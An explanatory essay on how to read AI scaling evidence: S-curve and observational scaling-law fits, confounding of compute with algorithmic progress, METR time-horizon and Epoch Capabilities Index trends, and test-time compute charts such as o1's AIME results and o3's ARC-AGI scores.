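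Scores have a floor and a ceiling, so a plot of score against compute flattens near both. On a test with four options, guessing gives 25%, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) by 2.2. This would raise a score from 10% to 20%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. Someone who saw only the rise from 90% to 95% might conclude that more compute had nearly stopped helping.

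Differences in test settings add scatter, or bias if they correlate with model size. For a maths benchmark, Mertens and colleagues had to combine scores from a leaderboard, which gives models four worked examples, and another source, which gives none. Some of their MMLU-Pro scores came from the models' developers.

### Fitting an S-shaped curve

The simplest improvement is to replace the straight line with a curve that respects the floor and the ceiling:

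score = σ(a + b × log C), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

David Owen tested ways of predicting benchmark scores from compute in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). According to Kearns, an S-shaped curve was the most accurate. Ho and colleagues, citing Owen, say that scores are especially hard to forecast before they reach the steep part of the curve.

However, Owen pooled models from different families, and fitting a curve instead of a straight line doesn't remove the confounding. In the invented example, a fitted b would still include the effect of better methods. Like the straight line, the curve can predict the next frontier model's performance well as long as compute and methods keep improving together.

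### One family at a time

Ruan and colleagues collected benchmark scores for 77 base models in 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes with similar training. They combined the scores into a few measures of capability. Within each family, the main measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

That is less impressive than it sounds, because most families have only three to five sizes. With three evenly spaced models, R² is 0.96 even if the gain from the second to the third is twice the gain from the first to the second. The estimates also vary a lot between the Llama families, which had four models each. The gain per tenfold increase in compute was 0.41 units for the first generation, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each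 year, but the estimates across families range from no saving to 50-fold.

A line through one model family may not show the same thing as the reference curve either. The Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters used about 8.4 × 10^22 and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so by the 6ND rule both were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and only the model size grew. With the constants behind the reference curve, the calculated loss falls by 0.100 nats from the smaller model to the larger. It would fall by 0.074 nats for the same increase in compute if both models had the best split between parameters and tokens. The family comparison therefore overstates the gain from compute by about a third, because the smaller model's split is poor.

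### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues also proposed a way to use all the families at once. Their "observational scaling law" has two parts:

capability = θ × log C + ν (θ and ν differ between families)

task score = σ(β × capability + α) (β and α are the same for every family)

Model families may differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but models with equal capability should get equal scores on a new task. Capability here means three numbers calculated from the models' scores on standard benchmarks, which together account for about 97% of the variation in those scores.

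To test the second part, the team usually fitted it to 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. For the two arithmetic tasks, they used a lower compute limit. On four tasks that others had called emergent, the predictions had much smaller squared errors than predictions from compute alone. The team also published their formulas in May 2024 and, by September, had 20 newer models to test them on, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the emergent tasks still held.

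The name is a little misleading, because the part that holds across families predicts one benchmark from other benchmarks, without using compute. Predicting the effect of a tenfold increase in compute still requires θ for the family in question, which brings back the problem of fitting a line to a handful of models. *Sloth* (2024) takes a similar approach, with skills shared by all models, because a single law typically fails to predict scores accurately across families.

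Kearns objects that the first of Ruan's three numbers mostly stands in for model size, and that the method ignores measurement error. In Kearns's thesis, a statistical model that separates size, capability and error predicted unseen benchmarks more accurately. But the thesis also describes a study of 591 leaderboard models in which size explained only 25% of the variation in a general ability factor.

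### Adjusting for date and developer

Mertens and colleagues kept compute as a predictor and also adjusted for release period and developer, using 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores, differences between developers accounted for 14%, and almost half remained unexplained. Even among models from the same developer and period, the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times the 10th.

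The slope depends on which models go into the fit:

| Models | Number | Increase in log-odds per tenfold compute (standard error) | A score of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 (0.19) | 69% |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 (0.14) | 71% |
| Major developers, smaller half by compute | 61 | 1.10 (0.24) | 75% |
| Major developers, larger half by compute | 61 | 0.47 (0.12) | 61% |

If the models followed one scaling law, the last two rows should agree. Uncertain compute estimates for large closed models flatten the line, which may explain some of the gap.

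The paper's headline claim that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier is easy to confuse with the 32%. The headline figure breaks down the scores of the top models, while the 32% describes differences among all 809 models. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. The regression attributes a gain of 2.9 to compute and 1.0 to better methods, offset by a loss of 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict.

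This breakdown relies on an estimate that GPT-4.5 used 10^27.6 FLOP. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and GPT-4.5 would look less wasteful. When Mertens and colleagues left out all the LifeArchitect.AI estimates, compute was still the largest driver of frontier scores, so the ranking is better supported than the percentages.

### Fitting the upper edge

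Zhang and colleagues estimated how well the best post-trained models perform for a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing leaderboard models to fit an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below, and evaluated 2,400 others. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the curve gives 56% on MMLU-Pro.

The curve was fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, so no more than about 4% beat it. That result is useful, but the three test periods lasted only three months each, and the check covered only amounts of compute that were already in the data. The curve did modestly better than a flat line that ignored compute, missing the intended share by an average of 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for the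 flat line.

Maths scores did not follow this pattern. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated upper edge of scores on a set of hard maths problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the newer models may have used more compute because they trained on more text, but a single curve of maths scores against compute clearly would not have stayed accurate.

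### Compute choices depend on the quality of the methods

Including release date in the fit doesn't fully separate compute from methods, because developers with better and worse methods release models at the same time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that a developer can use small experiments to see how good its methods are before deciding how much compute to use. A developer with good methods may train a larger model because it expects a better return, or a smaller one because it can lead the market without the expense of a larger one.

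In the first case, the fit credits compute with gains that came from better methods. In the second, it gives compute too little credit. Either error carries over to estimates of algorithmic progress. In the invented example, the frontier gains 14 points a year:

| Fitted gain per tenfold compute | Yearly points credited to compute | Yearly points left for methods | Implied yearly saving in compute |
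|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 5 | 2.2-fold |
| 10 (correct) | 6 | 8 | 6.3-fold |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 160-fold |

The errors are lopsided because a low slope both leaves more points for methods and makes each point worth more compute.

Whitfill criticizes the 2024 study that estimated a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms. Simulations used the dataset sizes and dates from that study and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when developers with better methods tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to use less (−0.5). Whitfill warns that these figures depend on how much methods are assumed to differ between developers.

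The direction of the bias in the real data is uncertain. One clue is that the 2024 study estimated a data exponent of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. In a first pass, Whitfill estimates that the study overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine, although the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

A ninefold error in the rate changes the total by much more than ninefold. If the error applied to the whole 22,000-fold gain, the corrected gain would be the ninth root of 22,000, or only about threefold over eleven years. That seems too low, since Gundlach and colleagues measured larger savings from replacing LSTMs with transformers, even in tiny models. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or using data from cases where something outside a developer's control changed its compute but not its methods.

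## Is a trend over calendar time a scaling law?

A developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much one recipe would improve with ten times the compute. A frontier trend, which charts the best result so far against the date, shows how much the whole field improved in a year. That improvement combines higher spending, cheaper chips, better methods and new kinds of training, and the chart includes only the best models. Anyone with enough money can retest a scaling law by training another model with the same recipe. No similar experiment is possible for a frontier trend, because nobody can repeat a past year with a different budget.

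### What METR measures

The best-known frontier trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without help. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and paid skilled people to do most of them. A task's length, t, is the typical time of the people who succeeded. (Where nobody had a time, researchers estimated one.) An AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to its results:

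chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the previous section, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a one-hour horizon and a typical β of 0.86 succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on five-hour tasks.

The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The horizons lie close to a straight line when plotted on a log scale against release date, and they double every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

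The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish these tasks much faster than people do. The human times also come from people who had never seen the code. On a few real issues from METR's own software, its maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than these contractors. Horizons vary by type of work, and they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks, according to one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026).

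### Splitting the trend into parts

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the horizon as a power of effective compute:

h = constant × (A × C)^θ

C is training compute, and A is the compute-equivalent gain from better methods. Since compute is spending times FLOP per dollar, taking logarithms turns the trend into a sum:

doublings of h per year = θ × (doublings of spending + doublings of FLOP per dollar + doublings of A)

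The exponent θ is the return on compute with methods held fixed. Whitfill and his coauthors estimated it at about 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They also estimated that better methods multiplied effective compute by 3.5 each year. The table combines these estimates with the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If FLOP per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, as assumed here, spending grew 2.9-fold a year.

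| Part | Growth per year | Doublings of the horizon per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.9-fold | 0.70 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 0.22 |
| Better methods | 3.5-fold | 0.82 |
| Total | 14-fold | 1.74 |

The total comes to one doubling every 209 days. The near match with the measured 207 days doesn't confirm anything, because Whitfill and colleagues derived the 3.5 from the horizon trend. The 95% interval for the 3.5 runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so the split is very rough.

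Even a rough split shows why the slope doesn't measure the return on compute. With fixed methods, ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold. Attributing all of the horizon's growth to compute would give an estimate of 7.2-fold. If budgets stopped growing while chips and methods kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would increase from 209 to about 350 days, even though no scaling law had failed.

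Slower growth in compute could do more damage than the table suggests, because researchers need compute to find better methods. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of research, in which E is the compute spent on experiments:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^b

Ideas get harder to find as methods (A) improve, so A grows at a constant rate only if E^λ, where E is research compute, grows as fast as A^b. In the long run, A's percentage growth rate is therefore λ/b times E's. If the growth of all compute halves, the growth of both methods and the horizon halves too. If methods were unaffected, the horizon's growth would fall by only about a quarter. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth reduces the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

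The sum also leaves out other parts of the trend, such as new kinds of training. Kwa and colleagues suspect that training models to act as agents sped up the trend from 2024, but they can't rule out that this was a one-time gain.

The frontier can also rise because it includes only the best models. Suppose models with the same budget and methods differ in horizon, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The best of two such models is on average 0.28 doublings above the typical one, and the best of ten is 0.77 above it. If developers went from two releases a year to ten, the frontier would gain about half a doubling even if the typical model were no better.

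### The doubling time depends on the window

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The table compares two of its doubling times with the original one. Each is used to project the horizon two years ahead from 5.3 hours, the *Time Horizon 1.1* estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was then the leading model.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
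|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 (the 2025 paper) | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 12-fold | 61 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold | 254 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 295-fold | 1,570 hours |

After two years, the forecasts range from a week and a half of full-time work to more than nine months. Each of the three lines fits its own data well, so a reader who sees only one cannot tell that the forecasts disagree.

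Trends fitted to shorter windows are also more sensitive to an error in a single point. Suppose a quantity doubles every 207 days, but its last measurement is twice as high as it should be. A line drawn from the first point to the last then gives a doubling time of 189 days over a six-year window, but 132 days over a one-year window. In February 2026, akimakimov estimated a doubling time of 45.5 days in *AGI Progress Journal* from the latest six months of models, which would mean 260-fold growth a year.

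The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR switched to a new set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the line. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models.

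Analysts chose 2024 as a starting point after seeing that growth looked faster from then on, which makes a fast estimate more likely. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and put little confidence in the trend over that period. But they found that o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

Later results favour a faster rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, calculates that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which it added to its results in February 2026, is about 12 hours. The frontier had reached more than half of the predicted horizon with ten months of the year left.

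### How well does METR know the latest values?

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, described in its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The software had penalised steep curves, so all the fitted curves were slightly too flat. The mistake raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but hardly changes the trend's slope, since lowering the last point by 20% moves the doubling time since 2024 from 89 to about 93 days.

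Flat curves can still distort the estimated horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record was strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours that could constrain the curve at the long end.

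The horizon for Opus 4.6 depends on several choices of this kind:

| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in their lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

METR considers the adjustment very uncertain and found no sign that the model had memorised the public tasks. It thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these decisions.

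The problem got worse in May 2026, when METR added the next record, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Those ends are 2.7 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every 207 days. METR now warns on the page that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. At the start of September 2026 the page had no newer model, so its chart can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed since the spring.

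*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could, even by accident, raise its model's score by training on similar problems. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticizes the wide confidence intervals and the shortage of long tasks. A commenter who appears to work at METR acknowledged the shortage but replied that the intervals mostly reflect the choice of tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's measured time horizon, so METR can compare models more precisely than it can measure any one of them.

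For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the level. An error in the level also changes a forecast less than an error in the slope. Going from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to a month of work (167 hours) takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the doubling time they used. It would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years longer if the doubling time were twice as long.

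This defence works less well for recent growth. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If the estimates are systematically too long, they inflate the horizons of the newest models but not those of older models. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has warned colleagues that this could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The paper's main author admits having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but stands by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months. Trusting the long-run trend more than the recent one seems right, because an error of a factor of two barely affects a slope fitted over six years, whereas the 89-day figure depends heavily on the newest models and the longest tasks.

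### What is a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index?

The research institute Epoch AI publishes another popular trend, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Models typically max out a benchmark within one to three years, so no single test covers the whole period. The index links tests through the models that took more than one of them, with a formula much like METR's:

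expected score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope (*a*). Software estimates all of them together from the table of scores.

Suppose a is 1 and an easy test has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0. A middling model scores 88%, so its capability is 2. The middling model also scores 12% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is 4. A new model that scores 50% on the hard test has a capability of 4. The old and new models are now on the same scale even though they never took the same test, but any error in the middling model's scores affects the distance between them.

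The size of a point on the ECI is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The two models came out 14 months apart, so this choice fixes the rise between them at about 17 points a year. The frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. If Epoch had set the same two models at 100 and 200, the frontier would have risen by about 75 points a year.

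The frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024, and the rate nearly doubled after that. This comparison doesn't depend on the size of a point, but it does depend on the S-shaped formula, under which equal steps in capability multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a line of models that gains 15 points a year would go from 10% to 33%, 69% and 91% over three years. Its score would rise by 23, 36 and 22 percentage points, even though it gains the same amount on the index each year.

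Epoch could just as well publish 2^(index/10) instead of the index. Every model would keep its rank, and with a matching change to the formula every predicted score would stay the same, but the straight line would become an exponential that grows 2.8-fold a year. METR could turn its exponential into a straight line by plotting the logarithm of the horizon and calling the units points. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Epoch's straight line still contains information, since nothing in the formula forces the odds to rise at a steady rate. But it can't show that capability itself rises steadily, because capability has no unit apart from the formula.

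The choice of benchmarks matters too. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilt the index with more benchmarks, left out eight that people find easy, and rated each reasoning setting of a model separately. The resulting values differ from the official ones. As for the date of the acceleration, Epoch AI notes that its paper on the method considered only a single sudden break, though real accelerations may be more gradual.

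Both the index and METR's time horizon began rising faster around 2024, which makes the acceleration more believable. The two measures aren't independent, though, because they cover many of the same models, and developers have trained recent models heavily on the kinds of problems that a computer can grade.

### Why do these trends last?

Frontier trends have lasted longer than most of the methods behind them. Between GPT-2 and the models of early 2025, the compute used to train the most impressive language models rose at least 10,000-fold. Developers also changed how they prepared data, trained models after pretraining and connected them to tools. The time horizon stayed close to an exponential throughout, with an R² of at least 0.96. Kwa and colleagues also fitted a line to models from 2023 to 2025, using only the longer tasks, and found a doubling time of 172 days. When they extended this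 line backwards, it matched the models from 2019 onwards within its margin of error. METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though the horizons differ greatly in length.

Averaging is one likely reason such trends are steady. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of 25 independent improvements, and the standard deviation of each is as large as its average. The yearly total then typically varies by only about 20%, and losing one improvement hardly matters. Extrapolating the trend can therefore be safer than extrapolating the record of any single method.

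But the improvements aren't independent, because most of them draw on the same budgets. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if OpenAI's compute follows its own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. Their data also suggest that returns to compute may shrink at larger scales, and allowing for that lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* likewise expects horizon growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL training takes up a large share of compute spending and can't keep growing faster than the rest.

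A trend that fits past data well can still slow down or speed up later. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and METR says that tiny changes in the data would greatly change the curve's estimated ceiling. Growth could also speed up, because a system that could do every task an expert can would have an infinite horizon, and reaching that point would require faster-than-exponential growth. In a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing the assumption about how much faster growth becomes can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Whitfill and colleagues exclude such acceleration by assuming that AI systems don't speed up research on their own.

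A new model has already risen above a related trend, in the length of problems that models can solve without writing out their reasoning. Researchers fitted the trend to data from 2019 to April 2026. Their median forecast was that the 50% horizon, the problem length at which models succeed half the time, could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put the horizon of OpenAI's newest model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because there were few tasks the model couldn't do.

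## What does a plot of test-time compute show?

A plot of test-time compute can show how much a single trained model gains from extra computation when answering. The model gets more computation as the line moves to the right, but its parameters stay the same. Such a plot doesn't show how much better the next model will be. A frontier trend, by contrast, compares different models released in different years.

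### OpenAI's two charts

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1. Two side-by-side charts show o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-problem maths exam for the strongest high-school students in the US, against compute on a log axis without numbers. Accuracy rises with the compute used to train o1 in the left chart, and with the compute o1 used while answering in the right chart. The label "pass@1" on the vertical axes means o1 got one attempt at each problem.

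Epoch AI argues that the compute axis of the left chart probably covers only RL training, though readers can easily mistake it for total training compute. If it showed the total, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of the pretraining missing.

Toby Ord read the slopes off both charts, taking each compute axis to span about a hundredfold increase. By his estimate, 100 times the test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times the RL training raised it from about 33% to about 66%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) repeats these figures but warns against drawing strong conclusions from a few points on an axis without numbers.

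If this reading of the test-time chart is right, accuracy rises 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so each 10-point gain takes about 2.15 times as much compute. The line can't stay straight, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. The table compares the straight line with an S-shaped curve through the same two end points. On that curve, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by four.

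| Test-time compute | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 110% | 94% |

Between 20% and 80%, the two differ by less than 2 points, much less than one AIME problem is worth. A chart that covers only this range can't show where the curve will level off, which might be well below 100% if some problems are too hard for the model.

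### Longer reasoning, more attempts and better choices

A developer can use more compute on an answer by letting the model reason for longer, having it try several times, or putting more work into choosing among the attempts. Many charts combine these methods on one axis, although the same added compute can improve results by very different amounts depending on the method.

OpenAI reported separate AIME scores for o1 with different numbers of attempts per problem. With one attempt, o1 scored 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a trained scoring function raised it to 93%.

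The way solutions are chosen can change the score a lot. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 solutions per problem. It generated many more and submitted the most promising, which earned 213 points. Submitting 50 at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection beforehand, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. But in that test the contest's grader was used to find the best solutions, which is more help than any human contestant gets.

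### How fast do repeated attempts pay off?

The effect of more attempts is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a whole benchmark, coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

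On a single problem, coverage rises quickly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching a coverage of c takes k = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p) attempts. Raising coverage from 20% to 80% therefore multiplies the number of attempts by ln(0.2)/ln(0.8), or about 7, whatever p is. If p is 1%, for example, the number rises from 22 to 160.

On a benchmark, the same climb often takes around 100 times the attempts, because the problems differ in difficulty. Imagine one with four equally large groups of problems:

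| Attempts | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 2% | p = 0.4% | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.4% | 16% |
| 10 | 100% | 65% | 18% | 4% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 33% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99.5% |

Each group climbs steeply, but at a different point. Their average rises by 31 and then 33 points over the first two tenfold increases, so it forms an almost straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis. That line looks a lot like Ord's reading of the o1 chart, although the model in this example only tries again, without learning or reasoning.

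Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every issue had been equally hard, 25 attempts would have solved nearly 99%.

Small models can gain a lot from repeated attempts. Pythia-160M went from solving 0.27% of a set of maths problems to solving 57%. But no Pythia model solved a single problem from a programming benchmark, even with 10,000 attempts. That result doesn't show whether a model would never solve a problem or would solve it once in 100,000 tries.

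The number of attempts is also a poor measure of cost or compute. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, whereas one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. When Brown and colleagues compared two Llama 3 models at equal test-time compute, many attempts with the small model did better than fewer attempts with the large one on three benchmarks, but the large model usually did better on competitive programming. A chart with attempts on the horizontal axis would not show which model does better at equal compute.

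### Why are the curves power laws?

For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could fit coverage with the formula

coverage ≈ e^(−a × k^(−b))

When coverage is high, the share of unsolved problems shrinks roughly as a power law, k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts per problem. That is odd, because a problem with probability p of being solved on each attempt remains unsolved after k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially.

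Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that the power law comes from the very hard problems. The argument can be sketched in three steps:

1. Suppose the share of problems with a success rate below p is p^b.
2. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with p far above 1/k, and has probably not solved those with p far below it.
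3. The unsolved share is therefore roughly (1/k)^b, or k^(−b).

With b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of problems left unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild assumptions a power law in k requires a power-law tail of hard problems. They checked 128 maths problems and confirmed that the failure rate on each one fell exponentially as attempts increased.

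The exponent b therefore describes how many nearly impossible problems a benchmark contains for a given model. If someone removed every problem with a success rate below 1%, the unsolved share would soon fall faster than any power law, with no change to the model. The slope of such a curve, which some people call an "inference scaling law", depends on which problems the benchmark includes.

A forecaster can also use this explanation to estimate the spread of success rates from a modest number of attempts, then calculate the rest of the curve. In tests on synthetic data, this needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute than extending a fitted line.

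### Coverage is not accuracy

Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one of the sampled answers is correct. When a computer can check answers, as with formal proofs or programs that have good tests, a user can find the correct one. Otherwise, coverage is only an upper limit on the share of problems a user could get solved.

The gap between coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) and the accuracy of the final answer can be large. When Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempt a set of maths word problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried picking a final answer by majority voting and with models trained to score answers, but the best accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

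Majority voting stalls because more votes only make the most common answer clearer. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and a particular wrong answer 10% of the time, the wrong one will win almost every time with 10,000 votes. Random guessing can also produce high coverage. On a four-option test, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

### What did o3 show on ARC-AGI-1?

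In December 2024, OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, made a much bigger stir. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of grid puzzles that people find easy and earlier language models had mostly failed. GPT-4o scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by the organisation behind the test, gives results for 100 unpublished puzzles at two levels of compute:

| | 6 attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
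|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per attempt | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Cost per puzzle, first estimate | about $20 | about $3,000 |
| Cost per puzzle, March 2025 | about $200 | presumably $30,000 |
| Cost per puzzle, December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

The attempts were equally long, so the 172-fold increase in compute came entirely from making more of them, and the last 12 points are not evidence about the value of longer reasoning.

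The cost estimates for o3 changed because nobody outside OpenAI knew what it cost to run. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, which raised the estimate tenfold. In December 2025, it switched to the price of o3-pro, which undid most of the increase. ARC Prize seems not to have updated one row of its table the second time, since that row still lists $66,772 for 400 public puzzles, ten times the $6,677 that Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted at launch. On a chart with dollars on the horizontal axis, each revision moved o3's points sideways, although o3 had done the same work.

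OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize didn't test a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize rightly left that figure off its leaderboard, since the missing puzzles tended to be harder. A later table in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* gives 60.8% at high effort, for $0.50 a puzzle.

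### Ord's test for real progress

Many people took the December result to mean that o3 was far better than o1. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord objected that the published chart has no results for the two models at the same cost. Even the cheaper o3 run used over 10 times as much compute as o1's low setting, and the more expensive one used over 1,000 times as much. o3's points were higher on the chart but also much further to the right, so some of the gain might have come from spending more.

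Ord's essay also points out that the brute-force curves in *Large Language Monkeys* look straight between about 20% and 80%, like o1's. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but the published chart can't show it. To demonstrate progress, a developer should plot the old and new models over an overlapping range of costs, ideally with brute force and human performance for comparison. Three kinds of change could then appear:

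| Change on a log-x chart | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The curve moves left | the same score costs less by a constant factor |
| The curve gets steeper | each multiplication of compute adds more points |
| The curve levels off higher | the model can solve problems that no budget would have solved before |

Ord is most impressed by a steeper slope or a higher plateau. A classic example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which game-playing programs use to skip moves that can't affect the result. It halves the exponent in the compute needed to search ahead, which doubles the slope on a log-x chart. A shift to the left deserves more credit than Ord gives it, because repeated efficiency gains multiply at test time just as they do in training.

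By this test, o3's result was ambiguous. Ord first thought it lay somewhat above o1's trend. After the March revision, Ord (2025) wrote that o3 was barely above it and that the training on ARC puzzles could explain the difference. The December revision moved the points back near their original positions, so Ord's first reading now looks more accurate.

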